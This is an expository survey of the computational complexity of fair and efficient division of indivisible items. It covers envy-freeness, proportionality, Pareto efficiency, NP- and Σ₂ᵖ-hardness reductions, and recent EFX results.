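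If no assignment is SD proportional, the planner can lower the target from 1/n to the largest fraction that everyone can reach. Aziz and colleagues show that the planner needs to try at most n·m² fractions to find it. For example, if two agents like three items equally, one gets two and the other gets one, so the best target is 1/3. But if two agents have the same single favourite, the best target is zero, which every assignment meets.

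### Why envy-freeness is harder

In the matching problem, each agent's target is fixed in advance. A matching algorithm therefore can't account for envy, which depends on which items end up together in another agent's bundle.

When there are as many items as agents, an SD envy-free assignment exists exactly when every agent has a different favourite item. Bouveret, Endriss and Lang proved in *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences* that deciding whether one exists is already NP-complete with twice as many items as agents. They reduce from exact 3-set cover, the problem of choosing some of the given three-element subsets so that every element is in exactly one chosen subset.

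The reduction creates an item for each element and three agents for each subset. Each agent has a different favourite, which is an additional item. There are also spare items, three for each subset that an exact cover would leave out. The agents of a subset {x, y, z} rank the items as follows:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | f₁ > f₂ > f₃ > x > y > z > spare items > everything else |
| Second | f₂ > f₃ > f₁ > y > z > x > spare items > everything else |
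| Third | f₃ > f₁ > f₂ > z > x > y > spare items > everything else |

The spare items come in groups of three, and the three agents rotate the order within each group in the same way. "Everything else" means the other agents' favourites, followed by the remaining elements.

In an SD envy-free assignment, each agent gets its favourite and one other item. The other item must be one of its subset's elements x, y and z, or a spare item. If it were an element from outside the subset, the agent might envy whoever holds x, because the agent ranks both of that holder's items above the outside element. If one of a subset's agents gets an element, the other two must get elements as well, because an agent left with a spare item would rank both of the first agent's items above it and so might envy that agent. Each subset's agents therefore take either all three of its elements or none. The planner must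 hand out every element, so the subsets whose agents take elements form an exact cover.

Conversely, given an exact cover, the planner can give each chosen subset's elements to its three agents, and give the agents of each remaining subset a group of three spare items. Because the rankings are rotated, each of a subset's three agents can get the item they like best in their group. They also do not envy any agent from another subset, because they rank that agent's favourite below all the spare items.

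### How many items possible fairness requires

Possible envy-freeness is much easier to achieve with strict rankings. Bouveret and colleagues show that a possibly envy-free assignment of m items to n agents exists exactly when m ≥ 2n − k, where k is the number of different items that agents rank first. This many items are needed because an agent who gets only one item, and not its favourite, envies whoever holds the favourite under all values compatible with its ranking. At most k agents can get their favourites, so at least n − k agents need two or more items each.

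When there are enough items, the planner can find an assignment in three steps:

1. Give each of the k favourites to an agent who ranks it first.
2. Let the remaining agents pick one item each in some order, and then a second item each in the reverse order.
3. Give any items that are left to the last agent to pick.

An agent who has its favourite item envies nobody if it values that item more than all the others together. An agent who picks twice envies nobody if it values everything down to its second pick almost equally, with a slight preference for its first pick over the items ranked below it, and values the rest at almost nothing. This is because, when the agent makes its second pick, nobody else holds more than two of those higher-valued items, and anyone who holds two picked both after the agent's first pick.

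Bouveret and colleagues define possible envy-freeness slightly differently, allowing any order of bundles that fits the ranking, even if no additive values produce it. This makes their standard the same as weak SD envy-freeness. With strict rankings, the condition on m is the same under both definitions.

Possible proportionality needs even fewer items. Aziz and colleagues show that n + 1 items are always enough, and that n are enough if everyone can avoid their last choice. With n + 1 items, the agents can pick in turn, and the last agent picks twice. The agent who picks in position i gets one of its top i items. If it values those i items equally and the rest at almost nothing, that item is worth about 1/i of the total to it.

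### How ties bring back the difficulty

Ties limit which values are compatible with a ranking, so an agent has fewer ways to be free of envy. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a possibly envy-free assignment exists is NP-complete with ties, by another reduction from exact 3-set cover. In the reduction, every agent divides the items into a better and a worse group and must end up with three items. Bundles of equal size then differ only in how many better items they contain, so the same bundle is preferable under all compatible values. The reduction therefore proves hardness for all three kinds of envy-freeness in the table.

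Aziz and colleagues left open whether possible proportionality is also hard with ties and many agents. A small change to a reduction by Li, Bei and Yan in *Proportional Allocation of Indivisible Resources under Ordinal and Uncertain Preferences* shows that it is NP-complete. They reduce from a version of 3-SAT. Each variable has one agent for "true" and one for "false", and both have the same single favourite item. The agent who gets it needs nothing more. The other needs two items from its second group, which includes the items of the clauses that its setting makes true. There are just enough items for everyone, so each clause's item must go to an agent whose setting makes that clause true. The change adds one agent and two items, which ensures that no agent can meet the standard by having exactly 1/n of each group.

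Li and colleagues designed the reduction for a planner who does not know how agents rank the items within each group. If every order within a group is equally likely, it is NP-hard to decide whether some assignment is certain to be SD proportional, or certain to be possibly proportional. But the planner can calculate the probability that a given assignment is proportional in polynomial time. Whether the assignment is proportional for an agent depends only on that agent's ranking, so the planner can multiply the agents' individual probabilities. The corresponding calculation for efficiency is #P-complete in the lottery model, because a trading cycle depends on several agents' rankings.

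They also tested four heuristics on 11 real data sets, each with 24 to 146 agents, in which reviewers ranked conference papers or students ranked projects. For every data set, a method that matches one item to each agent in each round found an assignment whose probability of being possibly proportional was 1.00, in at most 5.5 seconds. Possible proportionality is a weak standard, though, because an assignment that meets it always exists when strict rankings are fully known and there are more items than agents.

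### Adding efficiency

Efficiency also depends on the unknown values. Bouveret and colleagues call an assignment possibly efficient if no other assignment improves on it under all values compatible with the rankings, and necessarily efficient if no other assignment improves on it under even one set of compatible values. When two agents both rank a > b > c > d, giving one {a, d} and the other {b, c} is possibly efficient but not necessarily efficient, because each might prefer the other's bundle.

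| Fairness | With possible efficiency | With necessary efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly envy-free | Polynomial | Left open by Bouveret and colleagues |
| SD envy-free | NP-complete | NP-hard |

Requiring possible efficiency in addition to possible envy-freeness does not make an assignment harder to find. An assignment is possibly efficient exactly when agents can reach it by picking items in some order, where an agent may pick several times. The three-step method already produces such an assignment.

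It also adds no difficulty to SD proportionality. Aziz and colleagues start with an SD proportional assignment and replace each agent with copies, one for each item it holds. The copies then trade until no trading cycle is left, as in the one-item problem. Each agent's bundle stays at least as good after every trade, so the agent still meets its fixed target. This method can fail for envy-freeness, because a trade that improves one agent's bundle may make another agent envious.

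### Agents who care most about their best item

The difficulty of comparing bundles disappears if agents compare them lexicographically. Given two bundles, such an agent prefers the one with the best item that is in only one of them. It would rather have its favourite item alone than all the others together. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an heir who wants the family house above everything else, then the car, then the appliances.

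With these preferences, an assignment is envy-free exactly when everyone gets their favourite item. Agents often share a favourite, so Hosseini and colleagues study envy-freeness up to any item, which allows an agent to envy another only if the envy would end no matter which single item were removed from the other's bundle. If an agent envies someone with two or more items, the envy comes from one of those items, and removing a different one does not end it. An assignment therefore meets the standard exactly when every envied agent has only one item.

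Their algorithm always finds an assignment that is both efficient and envy-free up to any item:

1. Run serial dictatorship, so that each agent picks one item.
2. Find the agents whom nobody envies, and let them pick the remaining items in any order.

At least one agent is free to continue, because everyone else chose before the last agent and prefers their own item to the last agent's. The second step creates no new envy, because every agent prefers their first pick to every item left after the first step.

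The result is efficient for the same reason as under serial dictatorship. If another assignment gives some of the picked items to different agents, the agent who made the first of those picks is worse off, because it would already have picked any better item still available. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that their algorithm can produce every assignment that is efficient and envy-free up to any item. When agents have additive numerical values, researchers have proved only for special cases, such as three agents, that an assignment envy-free up to any item exists, according to *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026).

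The guarantee depends on the lexicographic assumption. In the first example, where agent 1 ranks a > b > c > d and agent 2 ranks b > a > d > c, the second step may leave agent 1 with only a and agent 2 with b, c and d. If agent 1 does not compare bundles lexicographically, it may well envy agent 2. A planner who is unsure how the agents compare bundles can let each take one more item after the first step, which gives {a, c} to agent 1 and {b, d} to agent 2. This assignment is SD envy-free.

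Strategyproofness makes the bundles even more unequal. The mechanism is strategyproof if the last agent in the order takes everything left after the first step. With three agents and 30 items, two agents then get one item each and the third gets 28. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no other non-bossy mechanism that ignores the items' names is efficient, strategyproof and envy-free up to any item.

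Some related problems remain hard even with lexicographic preferences. *Fair and Efficient Completion of Indivisible Goods* (2024) considers a planner who has already assigned some of the items. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the planner can assign the rest so that, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end that envy.

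*Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) gives an instance in which no lottery over whole assignments is both SD envy-free before the draw and always envy-free up to any item afterwards. But some lottery always produces efficient assignments that are envy-free up to any item, and each agent's expected value for its own share is at least nine tenths of its expected value for anyone else's.

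### Rank-maximality brings the hardness back

When agents can receive several items, a rank-maximal assignment gives each item to an agent who ranks it at least as high as anyone else does. Such an assignment is easy to find but may be very unfair. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c > d, while agent 3 ranks b > c > d > a. Agent 3 must get b, c and d, and agent 1 or agent 2 gets a. The other gets nothing and envies agent 3.

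Hosseini and colleagues prove that deciding whether some rank-maximal assignment is envy-free up to any item is NP-complete. They reduce from a version of 3-SAT in which every variable appears twice unnegated and twice negated. Each variable has a "true" agent and a "false" agent, and each of these must get an item that it alone ranks first. Two more agents divide a good item and a bad one. One of them envies the "true" agent if it gets the bad item, and the other envies the "false" agent if it does.

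The envied agent cannot have a second item. But each clause also has an item, which under rank-maximality must go to one of the three agents whose settings would make the clause true. So the planner can hand out all the clause items only if some setting of the variables makes every clause true. The problem stays NP-complete if agents may instead ignore a fixed number of items in each bundle they envy.

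The problem becomes easy again under a weaker standard, the maximin share. An agent's maximin share is the best bundle it could guarantee itself by dividing all the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. A lexicographic agent would put each of its top n − 1 items in a separate bundle and all the rest in the last bundle, so it gets at least its maximin share if it receives any of its top n − 1 items, or all of the others. Hosseini and colleagues use matching to decide in polynomial time whether a rank-maximal assignment can give every agent at least its maximin share.

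## Several items per agent with numerical values: envy-free and efficient at once

If agents report additive values, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, the planner can compare any two bundles for each agent. The planner can then ask whether some division of the items is both envy-free and Pareto optimal.

The question is whether there is an envy-free division that no other division improves on. Each of these two requirements can be hard by itself, and the two together can be harder than either.

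### Checking whether a division is efficient

Searching for trading cycles is not enough to check efficiency when agents hold bundles, because agents may gain only by trading several items for one, and there are exponentially many sets of items to offer. Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, show that checking is coNP-complete even with two agents. Their proof uses instances like this one:

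| Item | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 3 | Agent 1 |
| q | 5 | 5 | Agent 1 |
| r | 6 | 6 | Agent 1 |
| s | 8.5 | 8 | Agent 2 |
| t | 5.5 | 6 | Agent 2 |

Both agents value each bundle at 14, so neither envies the other. But the division is inefficient, because agent 1 could trade p and q for s, gaining half a unit of value without making agent 2 worse off.

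Now suppose that s is worth 7.5 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2, while t is worth 6.5 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2. This division is efficient. Agent 2 will give up s only for items worth at least 7, and agent 1 will give at most 7.5 for it, but no combination of 3, 5 and 6 has a total value in that range. They can't trade t either, because agent 2 wants at least 7 for it and agent 1 will give at most 6.5.

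In general, an improvement exists exactly when the values of some subset of agent 1's items add up to a target. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, since otherwise a computer can list every total that the items can reach. With many agents, however, checking efficiency is hard even if the values are small. De Keijzer (2008), in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems*, proved this with a reduction from 3-SAT, in which the only possible improvement is a long chain of trades:

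1. One agent, the owner, holds an item for each of w variables and values each at 1. It gives each variable's item to that variable's "true" agent or its "false" agent.
2. The agent who receives the variable's item can now give up its other items, one for each clause that its setting makes true. It gives these to the agents of those clauses.
3. Each clause agent who receives such an item can give its own clause item to a final agent.
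4. If the final agent receives every clause item, it can afford to give the owner a prize worth w + 1 to the owner.

The owner started with items worth w, so it gains only if the chain reaches the prize. That requires a setting of the variables that makes every clause true.

Bu and Tao show that checking whether a division is efficient remains coNP-complete when every value is 0, 1 or 2. The check is easy with only two possible values, according to a 2019 result by Aziz, Biró and colleagues that Bu and Tao cite. It is easiest when the values are 0 and 1, because a division is then efficient exactly when nobody holds an item that is worth 0 to them and 1 to someone else.

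### Why two agents are easier than three

With two agents, an agent does not envy the other exactly when it has at least half of the total value by its own valuation. A Pareto improvement leaves each agent with at least as much value as before, so if both had at least half, they still do. The planner can therefore start from any envy-free division and make Pareto improvements until none remain, which gives a division that is both envy-free and efficient.

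An envy-free and efficient division therefore exists whenever any envy-free division does. Deciding whether one exists is in NP, because an envy-free division proves a "yes" even if it is inefficient. The problem is also NP-complete, because two agents with identical values must split the total exactly in half, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a standard NP-complete problem.

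A planner who already has an envy-free division can still find it hard to compute one that is also efficient. In the example above, the first division shows that an envy-free and efficient division exists, but the planner must solve a subset sum problem to find it.

With three agents, an improvement can create envy. An agent's own bundle may stay the same while someone else's becomes more attractive to it. Consider these values:

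| Agent | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If agent 1 gets a and b, agent 2 gets d and agent 3 gets c, nobody is envious. But agents 1 and 3 can swap a for c, which helps agent 1 and leaves agent 3 indifferent. Agent 2 then envies agent 1, because agent 1's bundle is worth 4 and agent 2's is worth 3.

No division of these four items is both envy-free and efficient. An efficient division gives b and d to agents 1 and 2, because they are worthless to agent 3. Agent 3 needs a or c to avoid envy. Agents 1 and 2 have the same values, so they must get equal totals to avoid envying each other. If agent 3 takes only a, agents 1 and 2 cannot split the remaining values of 2, 2 and 3 equally. If it takes both a and c, they cannot split the remaining 2 and 3 equally. If it takes only c, the only equal split is the inefficient division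 we started with.

### From general values to six agents

In 2008, Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang proved that the joint question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for values that need not be additive, even when each additional item adds either 0 or 1 to a bundle's value. They left the question open for additive values. De Keijzer proved that it is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete in that case, and published the result in 2009 with Bouveret, Tomas Klos and Yingqian Zhang.

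Bouveret and Lang had also asked what happens with few agents or a small range of values. Bu and Tao answered this in September 2026. Their results for additive values are:

| Number of agents | Values 0 and 1 | Whole numbers up to a fixed limit of at least 2 | Any whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Fixed, but large enough | Polynomial | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
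| Unlimited | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Large enough" means at least six agents, because the hardness proof uses six. The proof does not show whether three, four or five would be enough.

When the number of agents and the range of values are fixed, an algorithm can add the items one at a time and record every possible combination of what each bundle is worth to each agent. It can then search these combinations for an envy-free one that no other improves on. With two agents, ten items and values up to 2, there are at most 21⁴ combinations, or about 194,000. With three agents the bound rises to 21⁹, or nearly 800 billion, so the method quickly becomes impractical as agents are added.

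If the values are 0 and 1 but there are many agents, efficiency is easy to check, so the second layer disappears, though deciding whether a suitable division exists is still NP-complete. The second layer also disappears if the planner demands the highest total value instead of Pareto optimality. With additive values, a division has the highest total exactly when each item goes to someone who values it most. This is easy to check, so this version is no harder than NP-complete.

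The hardness proof for six agents starts from a two-level version of the subset sum problem. Given two lists of numbers and a target, the question is whether we can choose some numbers from the first list so that no choice from the second brings the total to the target. Suppose the first list is 2 and 4, the second is 3 and 5, and the target is 7. If we choose only 2, adding 5 gives 7, and if we choose only 4, adding 3 gives 7. But if we choose neither or both, no choice from the second list gives a total of 7, so the answer is yes.

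The reduction turns each number x into a pair of items worth y + x and y, where y is very large and different for each pair. It also adds an item s and a few auxiliary items. Three of the six agents are there to make the others envious unless they receive the following:

| Agent | What it must hold to avoid envy |
|---|---|
| 1 | One item from each pair for the first list |
| 2 | The other item from each of those pairs, and both items from each pair for the second list |
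| 3 | Item s |

The planner's only real decision is which item from each pair in the first list to give agent 2. Giving agent 2 the more valuable item represents choosing the number that corresponds to that pair.

Agent 2 values s at the sum of all the y's plus the target, and agent 3 values it at that amount minus 1/3. All other relevant values are whole numbers, so the two can trade only if agent 2 offers items whose total value equals agent 2's value for s. The y's are spaced so that such an offer must contain exactly one item from each pair. Agent 2 has only one item to offer from each of the first list's pairs, but can offer either item from each of the second list's pairs. A trade is therefore possible exactly when some choice from the second list makes up the rest of the target.

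In the example, if the planner chooses only 2, agent 2 can include the more valuable item from the pair for 5 in its offer and get s in exchange. Agent 3 gains 1/3, and another agent with the same values as agent 3 becomes envious. If the planner chooses neither 2 nor 4, no such trade exists, and the division is both envy-free and efficient.

This proof needs very large values. For values of 0, 1 and 2 and any number of agents, Bu and Tao instead use a graph problem, in which an improvement is possible only if the graph has a subgraph where every vertex has exactly three edges.

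Σ₂ᵖ-completeness also limits the use of integer programming, the usual practical approach to hard problems. Biró and Gudmundsson could write the search for an efficient one-item assignment as an integer program. For bundles, unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP, no fast procedure can translate every instance of the joint question into an integer program with the same answer.

### Allowing envy up to one item

A planner can avoid both layers by accepting a little envy. A division is envy-free up to one item if, whenever one agent envies another, removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. In the example with three agents and four items, the division after the swap meets this standard. Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 4 and its own at 3, and removing either of agent 1's items lowers the first value to 2.

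When values are additive, some efficient division always meets the standard. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, attribute this to Caragiannis and colleagues, who proved that the planner only has to maximise the product of the agents' values for their own bundles. If that product is positive, the division is efficient for the same reason as in Nash bargaining. If every division gives a product of zero, the planner first gives as many agents as possible something they value.

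To see why the envy is small, suppose agent i envies agent j in a division with the highest product. Let uᵢ and uⱼ be their values for their own bundles. Among j's items, let g be the one for which i's value is largest relative to j's, with values vᵢ and vⱼ. Moving g to agent i cannot raise the product, so

(uᵢ + vᵢ)(uⱼ − vⱼ) ≤ uᵢuⱼ, which rearranges to uᵢ + vᵢ ≥ uⱼ · vᵢ/vⱼ.

No item in j's bundle has a higher ratio than vᵢ/vⱼ, so the right-hand side is at least i's value for j's whole bundle. Agent i therefore values its own bundle at least as much as j's bundle without g.

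Maximising the product of the agents' values is computationally easy for lotteries but hard when items must be assigned whole. If two agents value each item the same, the product is highest when they split the total value as evenly as possible. Finding the maximum would therefore show whether an exactly equal split exists, which is itself hard to determine.

The planner can find an efficient division that is envy-free up to one item without finding the highest product, though. Bu and Tao cite an algorithm by Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish that does this in pseudo-polynomial time, which means that the running time is polynomial in the size of the values themselves, not in their number of digits. The algorithm is practical if agents rate items from 0 to 100, but the bound is useless for values with 50 digits. Garg and Murhekar found a polynomial-time algorithm for whole-number values up to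 a fixed limit. So with values of 0, 1 and 2 and many agents, deciding whether an envy-free and efficient division exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but an efficient division that is envy-free up to one item can always be found in polynomial time.

Yuen and Suksompong proved that, among rules that maximise a function of the agents' values, only maximising the product always gives envy-freeness up to one item. Celine and colleagues showed that this remains true even if agents may ignore any fixed number of items in the bundles they envy. When all values are whole numbers, another rule also gives envy-freeness up to one item. It counts an agent's value of 3, for example, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and maximises the sum over the agents. This sometimes gives a higher total value than maximising the product.

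The guarantee can fail when values are not additive. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) studies submodular values, under which an item adds less value the more the agent already has. In some cases with two agents and eight items, every division that is envy-free up to one item is inefficient, even if each additional item always adds value. Under the same condition, two agents with at most seven items can always be given a division that is both envy-free up to one item and efficient. For three agents with submodular values, deciding whether such a division exists is NP-hard.

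### Allowing envy up to any item

Envy-freeness up to one item can permit a lot of envy. Suppose two agents agree on what each item is worth, and the first holds an item worth 5 while the second holds items worth 50 and 1. Removing the item worth 50 ends the first agent's envy, so the division meets the standard. But it fails the stricter standard of envy-freeness up to any item, because the first agent would still envy the second if the item worth 1 were removed.

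In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026), Ioannis Caragiannis, one of the researchers who proposed the standard, calls it the available property closest to fairness. With lexicographic preferences, a version of serial dictatorship always achieves it together with efficiency. With additive values, the two can conflict even for two agents:

| Agent | a | b | c |
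|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An efficient division gives b to agent 1 and c to agent 2. Whichever agent also gets a holds two items, and the other agent still envies that agent after the item it considers worthless is removed. This example works only if worthless items count among those that can be removed, as they do in most recent papers. The original definition counted only items of positive value. Bu and Tao cite a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether some division is both efficient and envy-free up to any item. When every value is one of two numbers, such a division always exists for some definitions and ranges of values, and fast algorithms can find it.

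For a decade, one of the field's main open problems was whether a division that is envy-free up to any item always exists, efficient or not. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) found an instance with three agents and eight items that has no such division. They initially wrote a logical formula that could be true exactly when a counterexample existed, and used a program to decide whether it could be true. The resulting instance listed each agent's ranking of all 256 bundles. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, May 2026) gives compact instances that people can check by hand, and the current version of *EFX Need Not Exist* also has a short proof.

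The eight items are two each of types A, B and C, plus the single items x and y. Agent 1 favours type A, agent 2 type B and agent 3 type C. Their preferences otherwise follow the same pattern. The construction has two stages.

In the first stage, an agent judges a bundle by the best pair in it. For agent 1, the best pair is A and y, followed by B and C, then A and x. Apart from relabelling, only one division is then envy-free up to any item:

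| Agent | Bundle |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, y |
| 2 | B, C, C, x |
| 3 | A, B |

The second stage makes B, C and x together worth more to agent 1 than any pair, and does the same for the corresponding triples of agents 2 and 3. Agent 1 now envies agent 2 even after one C is removed, so the division fails. No other division works either, because all these triples contain x. At most one agent can therefore hold such a triple, and the other two agents then need pairs that leave no place for y.

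The counterexample works with weighted-coverage values, a special kind of submodular values. Each item has features, each feature has a weight, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the features it contains, with repeated features counted once. For example, a second copy of the same book adds nothing. The counterexample therefore applies to all broader classes, including submodular values and subadditive values, where two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. It does not apply to additive values, where the triple B, C and x can become more valuable only if one of its items does.

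Akrami and colleagues extend the counterexample to any n ≥ 3 agents with n + 5 or more items. They also prove that three agents with at most seven items always have a division that is envy-free up to any item, as long as adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. Mahara had already shown this for any number of agents with up to n + 3 items. Under this condition, only the case of four or more agents with exactly n + 4 items remains open.

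A planner can weaken the standard further by asking only that each agent values its own bundle at no less than a fraction α of any other bundle after the removal of any item. The table shows which fractions are known to be possible for any number of agents:

| Values | Always achievable | Not always achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if more items are never worse | No positive fraction | Every positive fraction |
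| Subadditive | 1/2 | Above about 0.891 |
| Submodular | 1/2 | Above about 0.958 |
| Additive | About 0.618 | None known |

Mahara proved that n agents can always have a division that is envy-free up to any item if the planner may withhold up to n − 2 items. In the counterexample, withholding one of the eight items is enough.

With additive values, an EFX division always exists for up to three agents, and for any number of agents who have at most three different sets of values among them. It is not known whether one always exists for four or more agents in general, and Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists the search for a counterexample as an open problem. Akrami and colleagues cite a computer-assisted proof that one exists for four agents and up to nine items.

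For chores, which are items that agents would rather not receive, the standard is that an agent's envy must end if it gives up any one of its own chores. *EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) settles the question for four or more agents by proving that, for each such number, some instance with additive costs has no division that meets this standard. The case of three agents is open for chores but settled for wanted items. Four agents dividing wanted items with additive values can always meet the corresponding standard if the planner leaves out at most one item.
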